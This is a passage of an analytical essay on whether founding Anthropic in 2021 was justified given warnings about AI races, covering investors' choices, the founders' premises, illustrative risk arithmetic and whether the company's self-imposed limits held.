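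Personal motives are compatible with either reading of the founding, since a person can want credit and dislike a colleague while also weighing the risks carefully. In the 2013 race model, though, distrust raises enmity, which gives even a well-meaning team more reason to cut corners. By 2026 Amodei was comparing OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies. If he already felt something like this in 2020, it gave him a stronger reason to want his own lab and also made the race that lab joined more dangerous.

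### An investor who called it proliferation

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, probably knew the case against the company as well as any investor. He became convinced that AI was dangerous after a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky in 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). He later became an early investor in DeepMind and joined its board, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and met Amodei through MIRI. He offered to fund safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but didn't put money into the company.

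As soon as Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving, he contacted him. He told Semafor that it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but "on the other hand, this is proliferation", meaning that a new competitor might speed up the race. He invested anyway, in line with his general strategy to "displace money that doesn't care". He did not take a board seat himself, but argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who had been at the 2013 meeting and whom he trusted to represent his worries.

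Tallinn also discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who led MIRI, around that time. One of his concerns was that investing would signal approval. By talking to them, he took a precaution that the literature on the unilateralist's curse recommends, which is to consult well-informed people who may disagree. He has not said publicly what they advised.

By April 2023 Jaan Tallinn was disappointed. Anthropic and other labs he had funded did not sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems. Jack Clark said that Anthropic had a policy of not signing petitions. "Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor. He still thought Anthropic was much more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen, and believed it had delayed its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic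 or anyone else should be building such systems, and he now wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train them.

In 2025 he returned to the decision in an online discussion. He accepted that it was fair to ask why someone worried about AI would invest in it, but he couldn't see that the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He argued that well-known AI researchers have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would probably have had venture capital from the start, perhaps at a higher valuation. He had the impression that the founders had not wanted investors' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. He also gives much of his money to AI safety, and can give more when his investments do well.

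This is an argument from replaceability, the claim that if one actor abstains, another will do much the same thing. It is more convincing for an investor than for a founder, whose skills are much harder to replace. If Tallinn's share of the $124 million would have come from someone else, his refusal would have changed who owned the shares and who could influence the founders, but not whether the company existed.

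One critic of such investments replies that Tallinn and people like him supplied more than money. The critic thinks many early employees joined Anthropic because people concerned about safety seemed to endorse it, and that those employees' work accounts for much of what the company became. The critic also argues that investors find it harder to criticise a company or to support regulation that would lower its value. Tallinn agreed that his name might have helped with recruiting at first, but thought it unclear. He was more willing to question the company than the critic would expect. Two years after investing, he told a journalist that he wasn't sure Anthropic should be doing its work.

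"Plan A failed" and "not obviously better" are also compatible, because a person can think that a strategy failed without thinking that the alternative would have worked. We can't tell from either comment whether investing was sensible in 2021. His remark about proliferation is also from 2023, though his call with Yudkowsky and Soares suggests that he had the worry at the time of the investment.

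### An investor who declined

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI risk for many years, was also invited to invest in the first round, at a valuation of $1 billion. He declined because he believed investing would add to the risk. He did not want to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea, or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. He also wanted to avoid a financial interest that might bias what he thought and said about the company.

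Anthropic had approached several people from effective altruism and the online communities that discuss AI risk, and Dai suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement. He considered a more favourable explanation, that the founders wanted people who worried about AI to hold them to account. But as he remembers it, small investors like him would have invested through a separate fund whose manager held all the voting rights and was not known for being very concerned about AI risk. Anthropic told him that such arrangements were common among start-ups. Dai thought this was true, but the company could have chosen one that passed the votes on to investors.

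His decision rested on his impression of Amodei as well as on general warnings about races. He had read a private document in which Amodei set out his views on scaling, and it had given him a poor impression of Amodei's approach to safety. Tallinn, who knew Amodei well, had a better impression. The two could therefore have agreed completely about race dynamics and still made different choices, because the warnings don't help anyone judge whether a particular founder will be careful.

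Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted that his refusal had made him miss a return of about 350 times the investment, which he could have spent on good causes. He said he didn't, partly because he finds it hard to identify projects that he is confident won't do more harm than good. He named Anthropic as an example of well-meaning people making things worse. That he repeated his reasons after missing so much money is evidence that he was sincere when he did so, though he couldn't have known in 2021 how large the return would be. His earliest public explanation dates from 2023, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the founders' later accounts.

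He had kept quiet until then because he thought it bad manners to discuss a private document in public. His silence mattered because the remedy for the unilateralist's curse is for people to pool their opinions. Anthropic did approach several informed outsiders, but it was asking for money, and a list of investors includes only the people who agreed to invest. Anyone who looked at that list in 2021 would have seen Tallinn's name and might have taken it as approval from people who worried about AI, but would not have learned of Dai's objection or Tallinn's own doubts.

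### A colleague who left for other reasons

Paul Christiano left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and set up the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He seems the ideal person to compare with Anthropic's founders, because he had worked with several of them and shared many of their concerns. If warnings about races had led him to choose a non-profit, he would be a clear example of someone who could have joined a new competitor but held back because of the literature.

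Christiano told TIME that the biggest factor in his leaving OpenAI was wanting to return to theoretical research, which he considered his natural strength. He had spent four years there on experimental work because few people were doing it. The departure of Anthropic's founders affected the timing, since it gave him less reason to stay close to OpenAI and more reason to collaborate with people elsewhere. He also thought "a little bit" about influencing policy, and saw value in having experts whom the public didn't regard as "lab partisans".

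He had said much the same in the spring of 2021, so in his case we don't have to rely on a later memory. He explained that he would probably have left earlier if a colleague's departure hadn't left him managing OpenAI's alignment team. He also thought AI companies should have strong teams working on the safety of their best models.

At that time Christiano was also sceptical of a worry common among people concerned about AI, that their work might accidentally make things much worse. He thought they often overestimated how easily they could change the world by accident, and that a serious attempt to do good was more likely to make no difference than to do harm. Many of the people best informed about AI risk may have shared this view. If so, they could have accepted the whole argument about races and still thought one more lab would have little effect.

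His example does show that safety researchers had other realistic options. The Alignment Research Center later tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, so he got access to frontier models without building them. In 2021 nobody could have been sure that the companies would agree to this, and the arrangement depended on someone else training the models. It also didn't give him the control over a large model that the founders wanted for their research.

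### What made the difference

Of these people, only Dai is on record as staying out because of the risk a new lab would create. He gave up a chance to invest, and he could decline without changing his job or disappointing his colleagues. The founders would have had to give up the organisation they wanted, and either return to managers they distrusted or find other work. The same warning may well have influenced Dai more than them, even if they all found it equally convincing.

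The warnings also seem to have influenced how people took part more than whether they did. Tallinn invested but tried to put a sceptic on the board. The founders built large models but said they should not race ahead. These precautions were easier than staying out, though an easy precaution may still work. But people who had decided to go ahead for other reasons could have adopted them just as easily.

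Tallinn and Dai disagreed mainly about questions the literature didn't cover. Someone deciding whether to support Anthropic needed to know how likely others were to fund or build a similar lab anyway, how much an endorsement was worth, and whether the founders would stay careful under pressure. The published work explained why an extra competitor was usually dangerous, but gave no estimates for any of these. Tallinn relied instead on his experience as an investor, and Dai on his reading of a private document.

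### An employee's conditions for quitting

One employee took a more systematic precaution. The employee joined Anthropic in 2021 because it seemed an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well, but wrote down conditions for quitting before starting. Some were tied to particular events, and others depended on the employee's best judgement. The employee also decided in advance not to count salary or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

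The list grew as Anthropic adopted new safeguards. The employee would now quit over a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which requires stronger safeguards for more capable models, or if Anthropic misled the public about it. The employee would also quit if the Long-Term Benefit Trust were abolished without a good replacement. The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint members of its board. These conditions can't date from 2021, because Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023.

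Writing conditions down in advance is a sensible defence against motivated reasoning. Someone who has worked at a company for years and owns shares in it can easily explain away each new disappointment, and a note written before they joined makes that harder. The conditions also show that at least one early employee thought Anthropic might go wrong and planned for it.

Outsiders can't check most of the list, because the employee has published only a sample. Critics have also questioned whether the conditions would ever apply. Anthropic can change the RSP by following its own procedure, so it could weaken the RSP a great deal without violating it. The trust could also continue to exist but have little influence. The employee strongly disagrees with the critics' overall view of Anthropic, and says they would have quit and spoken out years ago if they shared it.

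Amodei believes that people can build AI safely, and writes in the 2026 essay that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". He does not say there what evidence would lead the company to that conclusion, and Anthropic would make that judgement itself.

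## Did the argument for founding hold, given what was known in 2021?

The founders did not publish a full argument for starting Anthropic in 2021, so we have to test one that appeared later. The nearest thing is Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on the company's strategy. At about the same time, someone who was considering a job there talked to staff and outsiders and wrote *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, which lists what would have to be true for the strategy to make sense. Together they give five premises:

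- Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic exists.
- Good safety research needs frontier models.
- A company at the frontier can influence other companies and governments.
- One more lab speeds up AI development only slightly.
- Anthropic will stay more careful than its rivals when that costs it money.

In 2021 there was good evidence for a modest version of the first two, but much less for the other three, which the argument depends on more.

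### Was powerful AI coming anyway?

The evidence for this came mostly from scaling. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown tenfold a year, and that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2 mostly because it used 250 times more. Several founders had measured how predictably models improved as they got bigger. Training also cost far less than a project like the Hubble Space Telescope, so companies could afford to spend much more on it. In 2023 Anthropic thought continued rapid progress was more likely than not, and said public facts supported a more than 10% chance that someone would build broadly human-level AI within ten years.

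A company can use scaling laws to estimate what it will get for its money, but they don't predict whether anyone will spend it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because money and regulation shape what companies build. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin also rejects the claim that artificial general intelligence is coming whether people like it or not. Samin thinks the companies could not carry on if everyone knew what people who follow AI risk know.

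Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* gives these critics some support. After GPT-3, DeepMind put more resources into language models. But Google's leaders turned down a proposal to pool computing power for one giant model, and changed their minds only after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. Large Chinese companies saw such models as an interesting addition to their research, not a reason to drop other projects.

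The founders' argument depended on OpenAI and DeepMind continuing to develop powerful AI without them, not on powerful AI being inevitable. In January 2021, it was very likely that both companies would continue. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in it. Probably only a government could have stopped the two companies, and none was trying.

The evidence that AI would arrive just as soon without Anthropic was much weaker, and a few years' delay could matter a great deal if researchers and lawmakers used the time. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) now makes a version of the argument for which the 2021 evidence was weaker still, that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Fear of the latter may be reasonable in 2026, but a Chinese researcher told Hao that before ChatGPT no team in China could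 have raised $1 billion for a technology with no clear use.

### Does safety research need frontier models?

Anthropic gives four reasons for working on the largest models:

- The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge an answer, which is pointless if neither can argue well.
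- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to produce convincing evidence of it.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it had to develop models itself, rather than buy access from another company, because it wanted to study their internals, retrain them and experiment with rewards. In 2021 this was truer of studying internals than of retraining. OpenAI began letting customers retrain GPT-3 on their own data that year, but customers could not look inside the model.

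However, some of Anthropic's own research did not need the largest models. Its researchers had used small models to find a mechanism that seems to explain much of how language models learn from their prompts. Anthropic also planned to train dangerous traits such as deception into small models, because they are too weak to do much damage.

Working with large models is also different from competing with the leading companies. A reader of *My understanding of Anthropic strategy* asked why Anthropic needed to be a "top player", and wanted a list of important behaviours that smaller models lack. The author's understanding was that philanthropists could not pay for state-of-the-art models, so Anthropic needed investors and revenue, and that being a major company would give it more influence on policy. These are sensible business and political reasons, but they don't show that the science requires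 Anthropic to be among the leaders.

In early 2021 a safety lab could have learned a lot by training its own model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had already built. Anthropic worried that excessive caution would leave careful researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". But a lab can be a year behind without being far behind, and the four reasons don't establish how close to the frontier a lab needs to be.

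### Would other labs and governments follow?

Core Views says little about how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs. In the note *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak complains that the essay discusses neither this nor why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's published safety work.

The founders had some evidence from their own careers that rival labs could share safety methods, at least when the methods were useful. In 2017 Amodei and Tom Brown had worked with Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, on a method for training AI systems from people's judgements of their behaviour. But they had done this without a third lab, and the method also made AI products better, which gives companies a reason to adopt it that many safety measures lack.

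The founders could also reasonably expect some influence through hiring. Few people could build large models, many of them cared about safety, and a company that hoped to hire them had to consider what they wanted. A new lab has this influence only if it competes for the same people. The researchers could also have used their scarcity to bargain with OpenAI, as Amodei had already tried to do.

The argument that Anthropic could influence governments was mostly that governments listen to large companies. But a company that makes its money by selling AI has reasons to want weak rules as well as strong ones, so more influence isn't necessarily better. Later events are evidence about whether Anthropic changed its rivals' behaviour, but nobody could cite them in 2021.

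### How much would one more lab speed things up?

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* reports an argument that a new competitor couldn't make OpenAI go faster, because OpenAI already intended to advance as fast as it could, and might slow it by attracting investors and customers who would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. The post also notes that the plan had a partial safeguard, since if large language models turned out not to lead to powerful AI, Anthropic's research would be less useful but its part in the race would also do less harm.

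The same post mentions the main indirect harm, which is that a second company building large language models makes investors and rivals more excited about them. OpenAI could probably also have moved faster. It had released GPT-2 in stages over months, and it could at least have shortened that kind of delay.

A lab that is already improving its models as fast as it can may still cut the time it spends testing them. Bostrom had argued that it was more dangerous for the leading developer to lose its ability to pause than for progress in general to speed up. The claim that OpenAI was already moving as fast as it could therefore addresses only the lesser danger, faster progress.

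Some people at OpenAI replied instead that faster progress could be good. If labs held back while chips got cheaper, someone could later use all the spare hardware at once and make a sudden jump that nobody was ready for. Building large models early would make progress more gradual. This is possible, but using more chips also encourages manufacturers to make more of them, and a reckless company could give the same reason for hurrying.

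### Would Anthropic stay careful?

*My understanding of Anthropic strategy* lists several reasons staff gave for expecting Anthropic to stay focused on safety. The founders had led safety and policy work at OpenAI, and few people had left Anthropic since it began. The company tried to hire people who took the dangers seriously, encouraged them to raise doubts, and had designed its legal structure to limit pressure from investors. Its staff had roughly tripled each year for two years, whereas OpenAI's had reportedly grown eightfold a year at first.

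Only the founders' record and the legal structure could have counted as evidence in early 2021, and the founders' record was mixed. A commenter objected that Amodei had run OpenAI's safety team but then spent his last years there leading the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. Others asked what taking doubts seriously meant in practice. The author thought Anthropic might well change its whole strategy if staff made a good case against advancing capabilities. The author also thought this was untested, because people who join tend to agree with the strategy already.

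Matuschak made the more basic objection that founders, funders and employees would all have enormous incentives to go faster. If Anthropic expected to resist those incentives, it needed to explain at length how it would do so, and Core Views did not. The explanation also has to account for the two earlier labs whose founders worried about AI. DeepMind had sold itself to Google, and OpenAI had taken Microsoft's money and begun selling access to its models. Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI had drifted, so they had already seen a lab with worried founders fail to resist these incentives.

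The founders could reply that they had learned from the two earlier labs, and that a company can stay careful if the right people control it. Two labs are a small sample, and their leaders differed from Anthropic's. But whether they would stay careful was also the easiest thing for the founders to misjudge, because they were predicting their own behaviour. One sceptic later wrote that the plan depended on trusting Anthropic's leaders, and that without that trust it amounted to adding another player to an arms race.

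### What the premises have to add up to

A simple calculation shows how the premises fit together. Suppose the first lab to build powerful AI determines what happens. If an existing lab is first, the risk of disaster is 20%. Anthropic's AI would carry a risk of 12%, and Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first. The total risk is then

(2/3 × 20%) + (1/3 × 12%) = 17.3%.

All these numbers are invented. If we use them, founding Anthropic reduces the risk by 2.7 percentage points, provided it changes nothing else. But a new lab may also raise everyone's risk by making the race closer or faster, and lower it by sharing safety methods and setting an example. Founding helps only if the increase minus the decrease is less than 2.7 points.

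If Anthropic's own risk is 18%, the total is 19.3%, and the margin shrinks to 0.7 points. In general, the margin is Anthropic's chance of being first multiplied by the difference between its risk and the other labs' risk:

| Anthropic's own risk | Margin if its chance of being first is 1 in 3 | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2.7 points | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 15% | 1.7 points | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 18% | 0.7 points | 0.2 | 0.1 |

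A one-in-three chance of being first would have been optimistic for a start-up with $124 million. If the chance was closer to 5%, Anthropic's own caution could reduce the risk by only 0.4 points, so the case for founding had to rest on making other labs safer. If Anthropic's published research cut every lab's risk by a tenth, the original total would fall from 17.3% to 15.6%, and the margin would grow from 2.7 to 4.4 points. Anthropic could try to raise its chance of being first, but it would have to get closer to the front, which would put more pressure on its rivals.

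In the simplest version of the 2013 race model, which the founders could have consulted, a third team raises the risk by a third, with the values used earlier. If Anthropic's entry had the same effect, the 17.3% would become 23.1%, which is worse than the 20% without Anthropic. The model's percentages were never meant as estimates, and in one version a third team lowered the risk. Still, a founder relying on a 2.7-point margin needed a reason to think the race effect was much smaller than the simplest version implied.

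The departures could also make OpenAI less careful. If the loss of safety-minded people raised the existing labs' risk from 20% to 21%, the total risk would be 18%, and a quarter of the margin would be gone. An increase to 24% would eliminate the margin.

The risk also depends on which lab Anthropic displaces. Suppose the existing risk of 20% is an average of two equally likely winners, a careful lab at 10% and a careless one at 30%. If Anthropic takes its one-in-three chance of winning entirely from the careless lab, the total risk falls to 14%. If it takes that chance entirely from the careful lab, the risk rises to 20.7%, even before counting any effect on the race. The founders thought OpenAI was careless, so they could expect to be closer to the first case. But they drew most of their staff and much of their support from people worried about AI, who might otherwise have helped another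 careful lab.

The calculation also includes only the risk from the first lab to build powerful AI. If an existing lab and Anthropic both build it, and either can independently cause a disaster, the risk is 1 − (0.80 × 0.88), or 29.6%. In that case, adding a careful lab increases the total risk unless it also makes the others safer.

Finally, the difference between 20% and 12% assumes that carefulness helps. Samin asks what good it does if Anthropic builds a system that kills everyone slightly before OpenAI would have. If safety is unsolvable and both labs' risk is 90%, the difference is zero. Anthropic treats this as a real possibility, and says its role would then be to produce evidence of the danger and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop dangerous development. That is valuable only if the company recognises the situation and speaks up against its own commercial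 interests, so the argument still depends on whether it stays careful.

### If someone else would have done it

The replaceability argument changes what we compare Anthropic with. Suppose that without Anthropic there was an even chance that another new lab, with a risk of 20%, would be founded, and that Anthropic's founding would prevent this. Half the time, the race would have been just as crowded without Anthropic, so the founders would be responsible for only half of the race effect on average. A net effect of up to 5.3 points would then be acceptable, instead of 2.7.

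There was some evidence for this in 2021. Investors were interested in large models, and researchers who knew how to build them could raise money easily. But very few people had trained something like GPT-3, and many of them were in the group that left. It isn't obvious who would have founded a similar lab that year if they hadn't, or why Anthropic's existence would have stopped anyone else. A new company can just as well encourage imitators by showing investors that there is room for another lab.

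The founders' argument also faces a dilemma about how replaceable they were. If they were skilled enough to give their lab a real chance of being first, they were hard to replace, and their work probably sped up AI development. If others could easily have done the same work, Anthropic did little harm but also had less to offer. The founders could reply that others could match their technical skill but not their caution. This may be true, but the argument would then depend, again, on how careful they would remain.

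Defenders are right to compare the founding with what would have happened otherwise, not with a world where nobody builds powerful AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) applies this test by imagining the AI industry with and without Anthropic, and he felt worse about the version without it. He thinks a frontier company can do useful things that others can't, and that these outweigh its contribution to the race, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic when he wrote this. He was also judging an industry with several strong competitors, while the founders in 2021 were deciding whether to become one of only a few.

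### If every careful group founds a lab

One more lab may do little harm, but critics can reply that we should judge founding as a policy and not as a single act. If every group that thinks itself careful founds a lab because one more does little harm, there will be many labs.

Suppose there are two labs, each with a risk of 20%, and each new lab adds 1.5 percentage points to every lab's risk. All labs are equally likely to be first, and each new lab expects its own risk to be 12% before the 1.5 points are added.

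- The first new group expects to save 2.7 points, more than the 1.5 it adds, so it founds a lab. Commercial pressure then raises its own risk to the same level as everyone else's.
- A second group becomes disillusioned and makes the same calculation. As one of four labs it expects to save 2 points, so it goes ahead, and then drifts in the same way.
- A third expects to save 1.6 points and also goes ahead.
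- A fourth would save only 1.3 points, so it stays out.

Three groups have now founded labs for reasons that looked sound, and the risk is 24.5%. The example needs each group to be wrong about itself but right about everyone else. Critics see something like this pattern in the sequence from DeepMind to OpenAI to Anthropic, each founded by people who distrusted the one before. (DeepMind itself had no such predecessor.)

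Defenders can reply that the founders could decide only for themselves. Some philosophers disagree. Under functional decision theory, for example, people should choose as if their choice also determined the choices of everyone who reasons as they do. Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic, accepted that it was fair to criticise him on this ground, and cited Wei Dai's refusal to invest as an illustration.

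Dai rejected that explanation. He had proposed a theory of this kind, but he found it very unclear how to apply such theories in practice and relied mostly on ordinary game theory and common-sense ethics. He guessed that one person's decision is hardly linked to anyone else's in the way these theories require, because people differ in how they feel about risk and money, which moral ideas they accept and how far they trust others. The group that reasons as you do might include little more than copies of you in other possible universes. His reasons for declining did not depend on any such link.

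Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to Daniela Amodei, goes further. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, he accepts the policy-level test for something like littering, where the world would be better if everyone who thinks as you do behaved differently. He thinks AI is different because too many developers don't want to slow down and would be pleased to see a competitor leave. He expects that even if everyone who shared his fears avoided AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

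This reply is good for 2025 but weaker for 2021. Few organisations could then train models like GPT-3, and people worried about AI had led the work on GPT-3 itself. If all of them had refused to build larger models, progress might have slowed a lot. The founders couldn't have arranged such a refusal alone, but several of them had written or heard proposals for coordinating AI companies, so the idea wasn't new to them.

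The policy-level objection doesn't need an unusual decision theory either, because people copy each other and investors learn from examples. Dai's worry about signalling approval is about this ordinary influence. Anthropic's defenders have particular reason to take it seriously, since their own case relies on rivals following Anthropic's example. If a successful safety-minded company leads others to copy its safety practices, it may also lead other careful people to think they should found a company.

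### What else the founders could have done

The comparison so far has been between founding Anthropic and the founders adding nothing to safety. They also had other options that might have reduced the risk without adding a competitor.

The founders could have stayed at OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI had a one-in-two chance of being first, and by staying they could have cut its risk from 20% to 16%. Founding Anthropic would then have had to beat a total risk of 18% instead of 20%, and its margin would have fallen from 2.7 points to 0.7. They had reasons to doubt that they could reduce OpenAI's risk that much. According to Hao, members of the group felt that Altman had settled the Microsoft deal and the release of GPT-3 in advance, while letting people who disagreed believe that they had a say. If they were right, staying would have meant using their skills to help a company whose decisions they couldn't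 change.

Another possibility was a safety institute that trained no frontier models. It could have studied small models, developed theory and tests, and perhaps negotiated deeper access to large ones. It would have needed much less money, so it would have had fewer investors to satisfy. Its main weakness was the one in Anthropic's footnote, because its access to large models would have depended on companies whose judgement the founders distrusted.

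Karnofsky sees no way to get the risk really low unless governments impose the same rules on everyone, so policy work was in principle the most important thing to do. But in 2021 there were few rules on AI, and hardly any politicians were asking for them. People who had built GPT-3 and had no company to protect might have been unusually persuasive, though the result would have been very uncertain.

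Carlsmith doubts that safety-minded people should concentrate only on restraining AI development. Restraint provides time, but somebody has to use it to learn how to make AI safe. He also points out that AI companies can support restraint by showing what good practice looks like, sharing evidence of danger and backing suitable laws. This is a reason to have careful people in some AI companies as well as outside, but it leaves open whether there should be an additional company.

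The founders could also have spent a year or two studying smaller models while they waited to see whether OpenAI would improve and whether governments would act. One person who left with Amodei told Hao that the group felt it was "on a clock", because each generation of frontier models would cost more to train and it would get harder to enter. Waiting would therefore have hurt them if they needed to reach the frontier eventually. But this reasoning also makes races dangerous, because it gives every potential competitor a reason to start before it is sure it should.

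Of these options, the evidence in 2021 best supported a lab between a small institute and a competitor, one that trained large models for research but deliberately stayed some way behind the leaders and sold little. It would have had most of the scientific benefits while putting less pressure on OpenAI. Amodei described something close to this in March 2022. Such a lab would have been hard to fund, because staying a fixed distance behind gets more expensive as the leaders advance. The founders would have needed patient donors, or a plan for when the money ran out that didn't involve catching up and selling products.

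### The founders' earlier part in the race

In 2025 Remmelt Ellen, who had supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, published the most detailed attack on the founders' case. Ellen argues that the founders sped up AI development twice, first by scaling up OpenAI's models and then by founding a competitor. In Ellen's view, each step did so much damage that nothing else the founders did could make up for it.

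Four of the seven founders had co-written the January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which showed other companies what they could gain from larger models. Ellen also draws on Hao's account of a debate after GPT-2, in which Amodei argued that OpenAI should build a much bigger model as fast as possible but delay its release, to gain a lead. Some colleagues preferred to scale up more gradually. In June 2020 OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers, reportedly against Amodei's wishes, and researchers at other companies asked for the resources to build something similar.

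This is important evidence because the plan resembles the later argument for Anthropic. In both, careful people would get to the front first and use their position to make AI safer. By the time the founders left OpenAI, they had seen commercial interests take over such a plan within about a year. They could conclude that the plan had failed because other people controlled the company, and that they needed their own. Or they could conclude that anyone who pays for such expensive models will be under pressure to sell them. Both conclusions fit what happened at OpenAI, but only the first favours founding Anthropic.

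One critic of Ellen's essay replied that when safety-minded people avoid this work, the main effect is to leave it to people who care less about safety, and the delay they achieve is small by comparison. Another said Ellen should compare Anthropic with the companies that would have existed without it, rather than with nothing. A third doubted that anyone could have prevented these advances, given the economic and political conditions. An Anthropic employee thought many of Ellen's facts were wrong and that the essay was too one-sided to deserve a detailed answer. Ellen had said that it was not a balanced analysis.

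The first reply is serious. If careful people can make a lab work much more safely, and each of them speeds it up only a little, it's better to have them there. But that supports staying at OpenAI as much as founding Anthropic, unless the founders had lost all influence at OpenAI. The second reply uses the right method, but it doesn't establish what the alternative was, and Hao's account suggests that in 2021 other companies were in less of a hurry than the founders may have thought.

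Ellen's case has a weakness. Staying out of the race afterwards could not have undone any harm the founders did by scaling GPT-3, so that harm shouldn't be counted among the harms of founding Anthropic. If anything, scaling GPT-3 brought their first premise closer to true, because by 2021 OpenAI and others knew that scaling worked. The founders had recently underestimated how quickly a lead built for safety would turn into a product that excited their rivals. This is relevant to their judgement, because the argument for Anthropic depended on their making the same kind of prediction again.

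### Racing on capability and on safety

In December 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz made an objection that applies even if Anthropic does push its rivals to be safer. He writes that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence so that it can also run a race to the top on safety, which encourages other companies to join both races. This might be worthwhile if the best safety practices were good enough, but he thinks Anthropic's are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the world gets more dangerous AI sooner, and the precautions it gets in return won't contain it.

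Amodei rejects part of this description. He writes that the race to the top means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them, not hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But Mowshowitz can point out that Amodei concedes a company that isn't ahead can still run the race to the top, though with somewhat less force.

The earlier example can be used to compare leading with following. Suppose that as a leader Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, which lowers everyone's risk by 2.7 points. Its pressure on rivals adds 4 points and its good example removes 3, so the net reduction is 1.7 points. As a follower it has half the chance of being first, which lowers the risk by only 1.3 points. But if it adds just 1 point of pressure and its example still removes 2, the net reduction is 2.3 points. On these invented numbers, Anthropic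 should follow. If its example removed only 1 point when it wasn't leading, the net reduction from following would be 1.3 points, and it should lead.

So the objection depends on how quickly a company loses influence as it falls behind the leaders, which nobody had measured in 2021. It is also a stronger objection to Anthropic's later strategy than to its founding. In 2022 Amodei wanted the company to work on models reasonably close to the best without racing ahead, which is roughly what Mowshowitz recommends. Someone could have accepted that plan in 2021 and still refused to support a company that meant to lead. A supporter of the plan who expected Anthropic to become such a company had good reason to object from the start.

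## Did the limits Anthropic set for itself hold when they became costly?

The case for founding Anthropic depended on the company staying careful when doing so cost it money, and in 2021 nobody could check whether it would. Anthropic has since limited itself through public promises, one-off decisions and perhaps a private assurance, which some of its staff deny it ever gave. Several of these limits have become expensive, and Anthropic has kept some and rewritten others.

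### Withholding Claude in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had about 50 employees and had just finished training Claude, a chatbot far more powerful than anything Amodei had seen. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that releasing it could have made the company rich and famous, but Amodei feared a release would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, so he kept it in-house for more safety testing. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic released Claude the following March and explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

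Anthropic had not publicly promised to hold Claude back, so releasing it would not have broken a promise. Perrigo thinks the decision to wait probably cost the company billions of dollars, and Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes Amodei calling it "very commercially expensive". Both judgments rely on hindsight, because in mid-2022 nobody knew how large the chatbot market would be. Amodei was giving up something of very uncertain value. A company of 50 people may also have had practical reasons to wait.

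There is some evidence that the race was a real reason at the time. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, talked to Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and got the impression that Anthropic meant to let other companies release stronger models first. Gwern described the conversation publicly only in 2024, but if the account is right, Amodei was giving this explanation before ChatGPT's success could have prompted it.

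Amodei suspects he was right, but told TIME that it was "not totally clear-cut". He compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In the 2019 calculation by Askell and colleagues, a company that is careful when its rivals are not gets the worst payoff, which is roughly what happened. If OpenAI would have launched ChatGPT on the same date regardless, Anthropic's restraint postponed the chatbot boom by about three months. Still, Anthropic kept to this limit for as long as doing so could make a difference.

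### A disputed promise about the frontier

Dustin Moskovitz, who invested in Anthropic's first funding round, believed that Amodei had told him of a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". Gwern had similarly understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for its safety research but sell access only to second-best ones, and would wait for a competitor to raise the standard before catching up. Nishad Singh, a former executive of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which invested $500 million in Anthropic, reportedly had the same impression as Moskovitz.

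Anthropic's first two generations of Claude fitted this description. Claude 2 could take in more text at once than its competitors could, but it was clearly weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. Then in March 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 and described its strongest version as "leading the frontier of general intelligence".

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, denied that the company had made any such commitment. When he was deciding whether to join, he understood the strategy as thinking carefully about when to release models, and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. He had talked regularly to senior staff and had heard of a commitment only once, as a rumour from someone outside the company. He put the confusion down to honest miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. Other employees reportedly said that staying behind the frontier had once been more a priority than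 a policy. Some people also doubted that Claude 3 was a big enough improvement to count as advancing the frontier.

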